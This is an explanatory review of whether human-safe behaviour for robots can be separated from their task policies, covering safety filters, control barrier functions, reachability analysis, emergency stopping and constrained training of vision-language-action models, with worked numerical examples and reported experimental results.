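# Can safe behaviour around people be built separately from a robot's task skills?

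## What the question means: bystanders, tasks and four kinds of separateness

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses, decides and acts through a physical machine. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) gives self-driving cars, warehouse robots, factory arms, inspection drones and assistive robots in healthcare as examples. Such a machine works in a loop. It moves, the movement changes something around it, and its sensors detect the change before it moves again. *Physical AI* (2026) includes this feedback in its definition of a physical agent. People nearby are also part of the loop, since a pedestrian who steps aside for a robot changes what the robot senses next.

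Most of these robots have a job that has little to do with the people around them, such as delivering groceries or cleaning a floor. They also have to avoid hurting those people, getting in their way or alarming them. Roboticists disagree about whether they can build this ability once and reuse it for every job, or whether a robot has to learn it again as part of each one. Some of the disagreement is about facts, and the rest arises because "separate" can mean at least four different things.

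### The robot and its task

A task policy is the program, now usually a trained neural network, that chooses a robot's actions to complete its task. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as π(Aₜ | oₜ). Here oₜ is the robot's observation at time t, which consists of its camera images, the instruction it has received and its joint positions. Aₜ is a "chunk" of the next several actions, and π gives the probability of each possible chunk given the observation. The expression has no separate term for a person, so someone standing beside the robot appears only as part of the camera images, and the policy's response to her depends on what its training data contained.

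The policies that now attract most attention are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers take a network already trained on images and text from the web and train it further on robot data until it outputs movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) defines a VLA narrowly, as a model that takes in both images and language and generates control commands itself. This excludes a language model that only selects from ready-made skills. According to Kadam and Parsa, most VLAs work from the current moment alone and keep no record of the past. This matters when people are moving, because a single frame shows where a person is but gives only hints about where she is heading.

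A VLA that maps images straight to movements is an end-to-end system, meaning that a single network, trained as a whole, turns sensor data into actions. *MANGO* (2026) contrasts VLAs with older modular systems, which split perception, planning and control into distinct parts. Engineers often add another part to modular systems to predict how other people and vehicles will move. According to Li and colleagues, end-to-end systems compute more efficiently but are harder to interpret, and they need more testing after development because engineers can see less of what happens inside them.

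For this question, the designs differ mainly in where an engineer can attach a separate component. A modular system contains a signal such as "person, 1.2 metres ahead, walking left", which any other component can read. An end-to-end system has no such signal, but a separate program can still check the actions it outputs. Such a program is a safety layer, which much of the literature calls a safety filter. It examines each action the task policy proposes and replaces unsafe ones with a fallback action, such as stopping or backing away. Some VLAs fall between the two designs, with one network passing a readable subtask or a sketched path to another that moves the arm.

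### The people nearby

Scholtz (2003), in *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions*, distinguished supervisors, operators, mechanics, peers and bystanders. Three roles are enough here. A user tells the robot what to do. A partner is someone whose actions are part of the task, like a person taking an object from the robot's hand. A bystander is anyone else near the robot.

More recent work also uses the term "incidentally copresent persons". In *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026) include in this group pedestrians who have to walk around a robot, workers who share a street with it and onlookers who watch from a distance, none of whom asked for the encounter. Zeng and colleagues showed 345 people in Germany and Japan a picture of a street-cleaning robot and asked whether they would accept such machines in their city. Average answers were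 5.74 out of 7 in Germany and 5.44 in Japan, and fear lowered acceptance in the Japanese group. These are reactions to a photograph, so they are weak evidence of what people do when a one-metre machine rolls towards them.

Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, filmed about twelve hours of delivery robots at work in two English towns. The robots were knee-high, with six wheels, and weighed about 35 kilograms. One pedestrian yanked a robot's antenna, and another interrupted a walk to press the button at a crossing for one, but such scenes were rare. People mostly paid the robots almost no attention but still made room for them, which the researchers call accommodation work. *Walking with Robots* (2026) reports the same pattern as a recurring finding about machines that their makers present as fully autonomous. At the commuter sites in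 *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), most passers-by didn't notice the robot, though a sound drew more glances.

A robot therefore cannot rely on bystanders to look out for it. It may also have a clean collision record partly because pedestrians kept stepping aside, so counting collisions can make its behaviour look safer than it is.

### One robot, three jobs

A home robot with wheels and an arm might, for example, carry a tray of hot tea down a narrow hallway as a resident walks the other way. She is a bystander because the robot's goal would be the same if the hallway were empty, but the robot still has to get past her without contact and at a distance she finds comfortable.

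Later the robot is loading the dishwasher, and she reaches into the rack while its arm is moving. Now she is an interruption. If she is taking out a cup, the robot should wait and then carry on. If she is putting one in, she has done part of the robot's work, and the slot it was aiming for may be full. In the evening she asks for a knife and the robot hands it to her. This time she is a partner, and the task requires the robot to bring a blade close to her hand.

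The three jobs fit a scheme built for testing robot arms around simulated people in *HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026). In co-presence, a person works nearby on something unrelated, which restricts how the robot may move but doesn't change its goal. An interruption changes when or how the robot can act. A contribution changes which parts of the job remain. In cueing, someone's behaviour, such as holding out a hand for the knife, indicates what the robot should do next and so changes its goal. The hallway is co-presence, and the dishwasher can be an interruption or a contribution depending on what the resident does with the cup.

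The knife example also shows that people mean more by "safe" than avoiding a crash. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes action safety (staying within physical limits on force, speed and contact), decision safety (doing something sensible in the context) and human-centred safety (moving in ways people can predict and trust). A robot that offered the knife slowly, with very little force, but blade first would meet the standard for action safety and fail the one for decision safety. Kim and colleagues add that a filter for physical limits cannot detect that handing over a knife is dangerous in context, while a program that reasons about meaning cannot enforce limits in real time to prevent a collision.

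### States, actions, reward and the failure set

Stating the rival claims exactly requires some notation. The state, s, is a list of quantities that describes the robot and its surroundings well enough to predict what they will do next. In the hallway, it would include the tray and the positions and speeds of the robot and the resident. An action, a, is something the robot can choose to do at each step, such as send a command to its wheels. The dynamics, P, give the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. Because the resident is part of the state, P must also cover how she moves. The reward, r(s, a), scores progress on the task.

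The failure set, F, contains the states that must never occur. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, describe it with a margin g that is negative exactly when something has gone wrong:

F = {s : g(s) < 0}

For the home robot, g could be the largest contact force a person can safely bear minus the force the robot is exerting on her. The robot's whole problem is then to

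maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], subject to Pr[ sₜ ∉ F for all t ] = 1

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The first expression is about the job and the second is about harm. On paper they are already apart. Whether a real robot can keep them apart is what the argument is about.

A robot has to plan ahead to stay out of F. Suppose it rolls down the hallway at 1.5 metres per second, and braking harder than 1 metre per second squared would throw the tea over the resident. At that limit, it needs 1.5²/2, or about 1.1 metres, to stop. If she is standing still one metre ahead and there is no room to swerve, nobody has come to harm yet, but harm is unavoidable. Without the tray, the same robot could brake at 3 metres per second squared and stop in under 40 centimetres.

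In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) therefore distinguish the states that are not failures from the safe set, the smaller region from which the robot can still stay out of F for ever. A small safe set is easy to find. For example, a robot that never moves stays collision-free in a static room. The hard part is finding a safe set large enough for the robot to do its work.

### Four things "separable" can mean

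One claim, run-time separation, is that the component responsible for people's safety runs apart from the task policy. This safety layer receives the state and a proposed action, returns an action, and needs no access to the policy's internals. The simplest example is an emergency stop wired to a bumper.

Another claim is that one rule fits every task. The obvious candidates for such a rule fail for the home robot. "Keep the hand thirty centimetres from any person" works in the hallway but makes it impossible to hand over the knife. An engineer could give the safety layer a different distance for each task, which would keep run-time separation but give up the common rule. It is also possible to have a common rule without run-time separation. Everyone who records demonstrations for a VLA could follow a single rule, such as never moving the gripper fast within reach of a person, and the trained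 network might then follow it in every task without containing any part that an engineer could remove.

Reuse means that developers train the ability once and carry it over to new tasks. It doesn't require a common rule across tasks. A robot could learn once how people respond to an approaching arm, then use that knowledge to keep its distance in the hallway and come close with the knife. A completely separate safety layer doesn't guarantee reuse either, because a company could still have to retrain it for every job.

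Oh and colleagues state that engineers need to compute a safety layer only once for any number of task policies, provided that the dynamics and the failure set stay the same. In the home, they may well change. A touch that is harmless from a padded gripper would wound someone if the robot were holding a knife, so picking up the knife changes the failure set. A designer can still meet the condition by adding the held object to the state and defining one large failure set for everything the robot might ever hold, but this requires listing the hazards in advance.

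The remaining claim is that safe behaviour does not reduce task performance. The fair comparison is with the best policy that never enters F, since a robot allowed to knock people over will often be quicker. Oh and colleagues prove that a robot with a safety layer can match that policy in the long run if the layer overrides only actions that would take the robot out of the largest possible safe set, and if the task policy trains with the layer switched on. A policy trained without the layer can do worse because it may keep choosing the same forbidden action and being overridden, a pattern engineers call chattering. At the dishwasher, the arm would repeatedly reach for the rack and pull back from the resident's hand.

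In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (2026) test a form of run-time separation. They put safety layers of different strictness over a learned driving policy in simulated races between walls, with no people involved. A strict layer and a lenient one both brought the car through all 60 laps, but the strict one averaged 31.4 seconds a lap against 30.4. They then lowered the tyres' grip without adjusting the layers, which still assumed a normal track. The car crashed in 10 of 60 laps with the lenient layer and in none with the strict one. The strict layer's extra caution was unnecessary on the expected track but prevented crashes on the slippery one, and a layer that cannot detect which track it is on cannot determine when that caution is needed.

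There are three competing views on these claims. The first is that engineers can build a single safety layer without reference to any particular job and place it over every task policy. The second is that what counts as safe around people depends so heavily on the job that a robot must learn safe behaviour within each task. The third is that a robot can learn safe behaviour across many tasks together and then apply it to tasks it has never done.

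## The view that one safety layer can serve every task

Supporters of a single safety layer start from the observation that a person is equally easy to injure whether the robot beside her is sweeping the floor or delivering a parcel. She walks at the same speed in both cases, and the robot's brakes are the same. If the ways a robot can hurt someone don't depend on its job, engineers can build one layer that avoids them, test it thoroughly and place it between any task policy and the motors. Whoever trains the robot to load a dishwasher would then not have to teach it to act safely around people as well.

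### How a safety layer checks an action

Many times a second, the layer calculates whether the robot could still avoid the failure set after taking the task policy's proposed action. If so, the layer sends the action to the motors unchanged. If not, it substitutes either a fixed fallback or the safe action closest to the proposed one.

According to *Physical AI*, a safety layer works only if its calculation finishes before the next command is due, the state estimate is up to date and a safe alternative exists. The layer also needs rules for returning control to the policy, or the robot may switch back and forth between the two. The calculation doesn't refer to the task, so a command to move forward at half a metre per second gets the same check whether the robot is carrying laundry or groceries.

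Many layers make the check with a control barrier function, which limits how quickly a robot may approach danger. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start from a function h(s) that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative beyond it. An older condition, which goes back to work by Nagumo in the 1940s, requires only that h does not decrease at the edge. A control barrier function applies everywhere in the safe set:

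dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that is zero when h is zero and grows as h grows. The robot may therefore approach the edge quickly from far away, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all once it is there. In the simplest case α(h) = a·h, where a is a constant.

Suppose that a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person, and let d be the distance between them, so that h = d − 0.5. The person is walking towards the robot at 0.4 metres per second. If the robot approaches her at speed u, the distance shrinks at u + 0.4, and the condition becomes

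u ≤ a(d − 0.5) − 0.4

The table shows what happens when a = 1 per second and the task policy's proposed speed is always 0.5 metres per second forward. A negative speed means backing away.

| Distance to the person | Highest speed allowed | Speed after the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 0.6 m/s | 0.5 m/s (unchanged) |
| 0.9 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |
| 0.8 m | −0.1 m/s | −0.1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | −0.4 m/s | −0.4 m/s |

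At the half-metre line, the robot retreats as fast as the person advances. If the gap closed as fast as the inequality allows, starting from 1.5 metres, it would be 0.87 metres after one second and 0.64 after two, and would never quite reach 0.5. When the policy proposes too high a speed, the layer picks the nearest speed that satisfies the inequality, so it changes the policy's action as little as possible.

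This arithmetic assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. Real robots can't, so the choice of a matters a great deal. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) simulated an object that moves along a line with limited acceleration and must stay between two boundaries. They trained policies through a barrier function that ignored the acceleration limit. With a = 0.5, the object stayed inside in 99.95% of the runs where that was possible, but it scored −241 on its task, compared with −219 for the best safe controller. With a = 3, it crossed a boundary every time.

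Writing h by hand is easy for a single distance and hard for a whole arm moving beside a person. Another method, reachability analysis, computes a suitable function from the dynamics and the failure set:

V(s) = max over policies [ min over time g(sₜ) ]

Here g is the margin that defines the failure set, so V is the smallest margin the robot will have if it does everything it can to stay safe from now on. When the robot with the tea is too close to the resident to stop in time, g is still positive but V is already negative. The states where V is zero or more form the largest safe set, and a layer that uses this set can wait until the last safe moment to intervene.

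### Why training inside the layer need not cost performance

The best theoretical support for the single-layer view is the proof by Oh and colleagues that a safety layer need not reduce performance in the long run.

They write Ω* for the largest safe set. In any state s, an action is safe if every state that could follow it lies in Ω*. A perfect filter, φ, takes the state and the proposed action and returns an action, with two properties:

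- φ(s, a) is always a safe action.
- If a is already safe, φ(s, a) = a.

The next step is to treat the filter as part of the robot's surroundings. In this "filtered decision process", the policy proposes a, but the world responds to φ(s, a):

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

The safety layer acts as part of the policy's environment, blocking dangerous actions as a railing would. The policy cannot carry out unsafe behaviour, so the reward contains no penalty for it.

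Oh and colleagues prove that a robot learning in this process never leaves the safe set during training, however bad its early policies are. They also prove that a learning algorithm that would converge in an ordinary decision process of this kind converges here too. Finally, they prove that if a policy's reward is within a small amount ε of the best possible in the filtered process, then the policy, run with the same filter, comes within ε of the best policy that never enters the failure set.

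The last result follows from the filter's two properties. Because φ returns only safe actions and leaves all of them available, a policy whose actions are filtered has the same options as one that chooses only among safe actions. The rewards are also the same, so the best achievable total is the same.

Suppose the home robot can reach the kitchen by squeezing past the resident, which is unsafe but earns a reward of 10, or by taking a detour through the living room, which earns 7. Doing neither earns nothing. A policy trained without a filter learns to squeeze past. If engineers then add the filter, it blocks every attempt, and the robot stands in the hallway earning nothing. A policy trained with the filter earns nothing for trying to squeeze past and 7 for the detour, so it learns the detour, and no safe policy could earn more. But if the filter is over-cautious and also blocks the detour,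 the robot earns nothing whatever it tries, and more training won't help.

The proof assumes that the safe set is not empty and that every training run starts inside it. It also assumes that the dynamics, the rewards and the filter do not change over time, and that the rewards have finite limits. Finally, it assumes a perfect filter, which engineers can rarely build. According to Oh and colleagues, the exact calculation becomes impractical when the state has more than about six continuous quantities. A typical robot arm has seven joints, and a person's position adds more quantities. Engineers therefore train neural networks to approximate the filter, but the guarantee does not automatically apply to the approximation.

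### Tests in simulation and on real robots

Oh and colleagues tried their method in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks for learning algorithms that must respect safety limits. In one task, a small car had to reach a fixed goal among four pillars inside a square wall. In the other, it had to follow a circle as fast as possible without crossing a wall. They did each training run five times, with different random numbers each time.

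They compared two filters. One used a neural network's estimate of V. The other, a rollout-based filter, simulated the car taking the proposed action and then switching to its fallback, and allowed the action only if the car could stop within 100 steps without hitting anything. With the rollout-based filter, the car committed no violations during training in either task. With the network-based filter, it committed some, but fewer than with two methods that had no filter. Both filters led to policies that scored at least as well as those two methods, and the rollout-based filter led to the highest score on the circle.

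These results support the claim that safety doesn't have to reduce performance, but the obstacles were pillars and walls that never moved. A car that has stopped beside a pillar is safe as long as it stays there, which is why the rollout-based filter could treat stopping as a safe ending. The experiment also couldn't use one filter for both tasks, because they had different safety margins and gave the car different numbers of sensor readings (72 and 40).

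Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024), in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, came closer to testing reuse. They trained one layer for a four-legged robot without using any of the controllers it would later guard, then tested it with five of them, two of which made no attempt to avoid obstacles themselves. The layer could update its failure set in a new place using laser scans of the obstacles around the robot. Each controller made ten runs through an obstacle course on a normal floor and ten more with an oil-soaked tarpaulin in front of the first obstacle. Without the layer, the robot collided in 31 of the 50 runs on the normal floor and 48 of the 50 on the slippery one. With the layer, it collided in 1 run on the normal floor and 9 on the slippery one.

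This is good evidence that a layer can work without information about which policy it guards, but weaker evidence that it can work without information about the task, because all five controllers had the same task of walking to a goal without touching anything. In simulation, the layer also cut the robot's average speed with one controller from 2.10 to 1.22 metres per second. Lin and colleagues designed the layer to plan for the worst disturbance it might meet, and they report that this could make the robot stall in cluttered places. To get the robot through narrow corridors, they had to discard laser readings from outside a 90-degree cone in front of it and switch off a correction for the network's errors.

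Zhang and colleagues tested a learned safety layer on a humanoid robot with 29 joints, using hazards meant to represent people. In simulation, the robot had to walk at a given speed and keep every part of its body out of marked regions. It did so in 99.95% of runs with the layer and 80.37% without it, and the layer reduced its reward by only 3%. On two simpler simulated systems, they froze a finished layer and trained a new policy with it in place. The new policy did about as well as one trained at the same time as the layer, which suggests that developers can reuse a layer when they replace the policy for a given task.

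The hardware trials used boxes in place of people, so they don't show how the learned layer would perform around someone who steps aside, changes their mind or reaches for what the robot is holding. Zhang and colleagues report no success rates for these trials and state that the layer has no formal guarantee.

One older experiment did change the task. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained robots to estimate danger in one set of tasks, then used the estimate to restrict what the robots tried while learning modified versions. The tasks were simulated navigation, four-legged walking and turning objects in a robot hand. The robots had substantially fewer accidents than with standard methods, but these were accidents such as falling over or dropping an object, and no people were involved.

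### What has to stay the same from one task to the next

Reusing one filter for every task requires the same dynamics and the same failure set throughout, and around people both conditions are demanding.

The resident is part of the dynamics, and she moves differently when walking down the hallway than when reaching into the dishwasher. An engineer could plan for the fastest movement anyone might make. In the worked example, that might mean raising the person's speed from 0.4 to 2 metres per second. At a distance of 1.5 metres, the robot would then have to back away at 1 metre per second, and it could move towards people only when it was more than 2.5 metres away. The same layer would cover both jobs, but the robot could hardly work in an ordinary kitchen.

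The failure set is harder to keep the same for every task. The half-metre rule prevents the knife handover, just as a thirty-centimetre rule would. If the resident reaches out at 0.4 metres per second from 0.8 metres away, the robot backs away from her hand. More training won't help, because every state in which she takes the knife belongs to the failure set. The theorem still holds, since a robot that trains inside the filter will match the best policy that obeys the rule, but that policy never hands over the knife. Removing the rule for all tasks would allow the handover, but it would also let the robot brush past her in the hallway with the knife in its gripper.

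A safety layer can stop working when the robot carries a different object. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) describes a layer for robots that move objects near the terminals of a battery. In simulation, the layer reduced the rate of hazardous events from 18–30% to at most 0.5% for three different objects. With a second policy, which carried a bowl, the rate was 9.4% with or without the layer. The researchers concluded that engineers should adjust the layer's safety margins whenever the shape of the load changes.

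A layer also needs a safe action to fall back on. Ames and colleagues count h as a control barrier function only if the robot always has an available action that satisfies the inequality. In the worked example, the robot has to be able to retreat at 0.4 metres per second. A robot with its back to a wall can't do that, and if it stops, the person will keep walking and cross the half-metre line. Stopping is a much better fallback beside a pillar than in front of someone who hasn't noticed the robot, and in some jobs stopping is itself dangerous.

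Zhang and colleagues designed their layer to choose the least harmful action when no safe one is left. In a second simulated task, they pushed the humanoid at the start of each run. After a hard push, it stopped trying to balance and fell away from the protected region. It stayed out of the region in 85% of runs, compared with 22% without the layer, but its average reward dropped from 123 to 80. This worked because they had defined failure as entering the region, so falling over didn't count. If the humanoid were carrying a pan of boiling water, an engineer would have to define failure differently.

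The last condition is that the policy trains with the layer switched on. Zhang and colleagues found that without this training, the average score dropped from 19.20 to 8.96 in a simulated driving task much like the circle task described above. Developers usually train vision-language-action models to imitate demonstrations (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026, *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*). A robot trained this way gets no practice at working around a layer's interventions, so the theorem does not guarantee that it will perform well when engineers add one later.

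### The engineering case for a separate layer

Kim and colleagues defend separate safety layers, which they call guardrails, for reasons that don't depend on the theorem. Engineers can check a guardrail without verifying the whole network it guards, and can update it without changing the policy when the safety requirements change. The policy also cannot bypass the guardrail, because every command has to pass through it before reaching the motors.

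Training the policy itself to be careful provides no such barrier. If a careful policy misjudges a situation its training didn't cover, no other component will stop the robot from acting on the mistake. Such mistakes are likely in the worst situations, because robots' training data contain very few serious accidents. Kim and colleagues therefore want the guardrail to share no parameters with the policy and as little training data as possible, so that the two are unlikely to fail together.

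This is a strong argument for run-time separation, but not for a common rule or for reuse. Kim and colleagues concede that a physical filter cannot judge context. They add that such filters need someone to define the unsafe states in advance, and need an accurate model of how the robot and its surroundings move.

Their design uses two gates. A decision gate checks the robot's plan and can reject it or prompt the user to clarify. An action gate limits the robot's movements. They illustrate the design with a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A monitor converts the danger of a burn into a distance that the action gate can enforce. The robot would slow down, keep 1.0 metre from the child rather than the 0.3 metres needed to avoid a collision, and take the pan to a place further away. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot freeze with the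 pan in its grip. The example shows how the parts would fit together, but it is not an experiment.

In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a layer that works partly in this way. A language model receives the name of the object in the gripper and a list of the things around it, and returns the limits that apply. A robot holding a cup of water, for instance, must keep the cup upright and must not move it above a laptop. The model also outputs where the robot should be cautious, and the layer then changes α, the function that limits how fast the robot may approach an edge. If holding a knife halved the constant a in the worked example, a robot 1.5 metres from the walking person could approach at only 0.1 metres per second instead of 0.6.

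With this arrangement, engineers can use the same enforcement method for many tasks, while the limits depend on what the robot is doing. Extra caution does not solve the handover, because the layer still needs input showing that the resident has asked for the knife and that the half-metre rule no longer applies to her but still applies to her child.

Tabbara and colleagues found that existing safety layers usually need a new design or new training when the failures they must prevent change, so they tested a layer that takes its limits directly from a sentence such as "avoid the wine bottle". In a simulated task, a robot arm had to move a block without hitting the objects named in the sentence. Using camera images, the arm hit one in 46% of runs with the layer and 76% without it, but the layer also cut task completion from 100% of runs to 40%. In a wiping task, the layer reduced collisions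 only from 84% to 72%.

The layer had some success with new objects, but was less reliable with them. In a separate test where the arm headed straight for a forbidden object, the collision rate was 26% for objects used in training and 52% for new ones. Tabbara and colleagues also tested eleven vision-language models on judging from images whether a robot had broken a rule. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 was the most accurate overall, but it detected only 56% of the violations.

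Using a large model to interpret the context also weakens the argument for independent checking. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the model and the policy may have learned from much of the same data, so both could misread a scene in the same way. The model may also be slow, so they suggest that the action gate should apply cautious limits until the decision gate has finished reasoning. But during a handover, a limit such as the half-metre rule would keep the knife out of the resident's reach.

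## The view that safe behaviour around people must be learned within each task

The half-metre rule prevents the knife handover because whoever wrote it did not anticipate that task. Supporters of the second view expect the same problem with any rule engineers write in advance. They want the robot to learn how to respond to people from the same data, and in the same network, as the task itself.

### People change the job

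A safety layer restricts how the robot may move. That is enough when a person is only nearby, but in the scheme from HARP-Bench, a person may also interrupt the job, do part of it or reveal a new goal. Suppose the home robot is about to put a plate into a dishwasher slot when the resident puts her cup there. The layer replaces the unsafe movement with the nearest safe one, which is to hold the plate just short of the cup. The robot should use another slot, but that takes a new plan, not small corrections to the original movement.

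When the resident filled the slot, this changed which actions earn a reward as well as which are safe. The layer deals only with safety, so the task policy still has to learn how to respond to people. Supporters of the second view see little reason to leave avoidance out of that training, since the same examples could teach it too.

A defender of the layer can reply that replanning is a matter of competence rather than safety, since a robot that holds a plate in mid-air has not hurt anyone. That reply is sound if safe behaviour means only avoiding injury, but less convincing if safe behaviour also includes staying out of people's way, because the arm is now blocking the dishwasher.

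Letting people's behaviour and requests reshape everything the robot does is also risky. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, imagine a homeowner who bars the robot from a room and a guest who asks it to go in. The guest may propose a task but has no authority to lift the restriction. The paper suggests giving a vision-language-action (VLA) model the task and the safety requirement as separate inputs, with a check outside the model on who may change the requirement. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues have not built or tested this design.

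### Contact is the job

A robot has to touch a person to dress her or lift her out of bed, so a rule against contact would prevent it from doing either task. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines contact-rich tasks as those that require sustained, changing contact in which motion and force depend on each other. Massaging a person is one of its examples. The definition excludes obstacle avoidance, which a robot can do without touching anything.

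Engineers could limit force instead of distance, but the right limit is hard to fix in advance. If a controller behaves like a spring, its force is its stiffness multiplied by the distance between the point of contact and the position it is commanded to reach. The same command to move a hand 2 centimetres past the surface of someone's shoulder therefore produces 10 newtons at a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre and 100 newtons at 5,000. The right force also depends on the part of the body and the stage of the job, since guiding an arm into a sleeve takes more force than a robot should apply to a face.

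The survey also reports that a single control barrier function often stops being valid when a robot goes from moving freely to touching, sticking or sliding, because the robot's dynamics change abruptly. Engineers may need a different function for each kind of contact.

This is a good argument against using one rule for every task, but a weaker one against a separate safety layer. The survey also describes filters that adjust a learned policy's commands to keep contact forces within limits. Such a filter could protect a person while a robot dresses them if the filter received the right force limit for each stage, but the designer would then have to build much knowledge about dressing into the filter or its inputs.

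### The safe way to stop depends on the job

Stopping is the usual fallback when a layer rejects an action. Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, measured how emergency stops affect an open container of water. A robot arm carried a cylinder 8 centimetres wide along a curved path, and they triggered a stop at one of two points. They compared two controllers that both braked quickly while avoiding sudden changes in acceleration. One also modelled the water as a pendulum to predict its motion, and was designed to limit the tilt of the water's surface relative to the container to 5 degrees.

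With 6 centimetres of water, the controller without the liquid model stopped the arm in 0.72 seconds at the first point, and the surface tilted by 26.4 degrees. The controller with the model took 0.99 seconds and kept the tilt to 5.0 degrees. At the second point both took about 0.7 seconds, and the surface tilted by 8.9 degrees without the model and 5.7 degrees with it. Stopping without a spill therefore takes longer only in some movements.

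In a container of that width, a tilt of 26.4 degrees raises the water at the edge by about 2 centimetres, compared with 3.5 millimetres at 5 degrees. If a cup of hot tea were filled to within a centimetre of the rim, the faster stop could spill it on the person it was meant to protect. The slower stop could let the arm hit the person. The arm was moving at about half a metre per second at the first point, so if it slowed evenly, the extra 0.27 seconds would carry it roughly 7 centimetres further. Tsai and colleagues point out that a gentler stop can avoid both the collision and the spill only if it begins earlier.

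Hynninen and Kyrki designed their controller as an add-on to existing motion planners, so their work also supports separation at run time. But the add-on needs information about the load. When they filled the same container to 10 centimetres and made the model's pendulum 50% too long, the tilt rose from 5.3 to 7.7 degrees. The controller also assumes that the arm can move freely in any direction while stopping and that every direction is equally dangerous. The second assumption is false when a person is on one side.

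A humanoid robot, however, falls over if someone cuts its power. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, studied one that carried an object from a conveyor cart to another area and put it down. Its emergency stop was a separate controller that brought the robot to a standing posture without any information about its surroundings. They recorded the robot at work, replayed moments from those runs in simulation and triggered the stop at each one. Triggering the stop led to a collision or a fall in about 35% of the evenly sampled moments.

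The danger was highest when the robot picked up or put down the object, and low while it walked. In a typical unsafe stop, the legs stayed in place and the upper body hit something. Sun and colleagues trained a network to predict from the robot's current state whether a stop would succeed. On five new runs by the real robot, the network flagged 94.1% of the unsafe moments as unsafe, but also 30% of the safe ones. They limited the network to one task in one place because they think safe behaviour depends heavily on context.

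Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, argue that developers should train emergency stopping once for each type of robot. Using the same model of humanoid, they trained a stop policy on interrupted walking, then tested it in simulation from postures and speeds taken from recordings of people moving in many different ways. Without retraining, the policy brought the robot to a stable stop in 96.4% of 179,650 trials.

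The two results are compatible, because Long and colleagues counted falls, not collisions with people or furniture. They also trained networks to predict whether a stop would succeed. On unfamiliar movements, the networks missed 14–15% of failures without arm data and about 18% with full data. The position of the arms was a poor guide to whether the robot would keep its balance, but it matters far more to someone standing within reach. A robot may therefore be able to use the same method of staying upright in every job, while what it should do with its arms still depends on the job.

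### What a fixed signal leaves out

Suppose the perception module of a modular system sends the planner the signal "person, 1.2 metres ahead, walking left". This could describe someone who has seen the robot and is slowing down, or someone reading her phone. The planner must respond to both in the same way. If half of the people who fit the description give way, a robot that waits three seconds for everyone waits unnecessarily half the time. A policy that could distinguish the two from gaze and gait would wait only when it needed to, for an average of 1.5 seconds per person.

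The general point is simple to prove. Let o be the full observation, z(o) the signal made from it, and J(π) the total reward that a policy π can expect. Then

max J(π) over policies that use z(o) ≤ max J(π) over policies that use o

because any policy that uses the signal could also compute it from the full observation. With joint training, developers adjust perception and action together, so a network may come to use a glance or a moment's hesitation that no engineer thought to include.

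However, the inequality compares the best possible policies, and training may not find the best one. A network can learn to use gaze only if its training data include people who look and hesitate, and if responding well to them improves its score. An engineer who discovers that gaze matters can also add it to the signal. The argument is therefore a reason to try joint training, but only experiments can show whether it works.

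### Training for the task and for safety together

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, started with a VLA that had learned household tasks by imitation and trained it further by trial and error in simulated homes. The robot earned a reward r for progress and incurred a cost c of 1 whenever it broke a safety rule. The aim was to

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ], subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ b

where b is the limit on expected cost. This is a weaker demand than never entering the failure set, because it restricts only the average.

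To enforce the limit, the method puts a price on cost. The price, λ, is called a Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between adjusting the network to increase reward minus λ times cost, and updating the price:

λ ← λ + α(J_c − b)

Here J_c is the policy's current average cost and α is the step size. The multiplier rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while the cost is under it, but never goes below zero.

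Zhang and colleagues started λ at 0.001 and set α to 0.035. They set b to 20% of the cost of a policy trained only to complete the task, which was 11.6, so b was 2.32. If training began with a policy that had the same cost of 11.6, the first update would give

λ = 0.001 + 0.035 × (11.6 − 2.32) ≈ 0.326

Before this update, taking a shortcut for one extra unit of reward would be worthwhile even if the robot broke hundreds of rules, but afterwards only if it was expected to break no more than three. If the average cost then fell to 6, the next update would raise λ again, to about 0.455.

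The rules covered five hazards, none involving a person: tight corners, obstacles that had gone out of view, groups of fragile objects, precariously balanced objects, and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. Zhang and colleagues tested the trained robots in houses not used in training, with about 170 to 200 runs per task. They compared SafeVLA with training for the task alone and with training that included a penalty for cost in the reward. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average cost per run.

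| Task | Task reward only | Penalty in the reward | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%; 12.4 | 75.0%; 4.8 | 86.5%; 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%; 7.1 | 91.8%; 7.5 | 92.8%; 0.4 |
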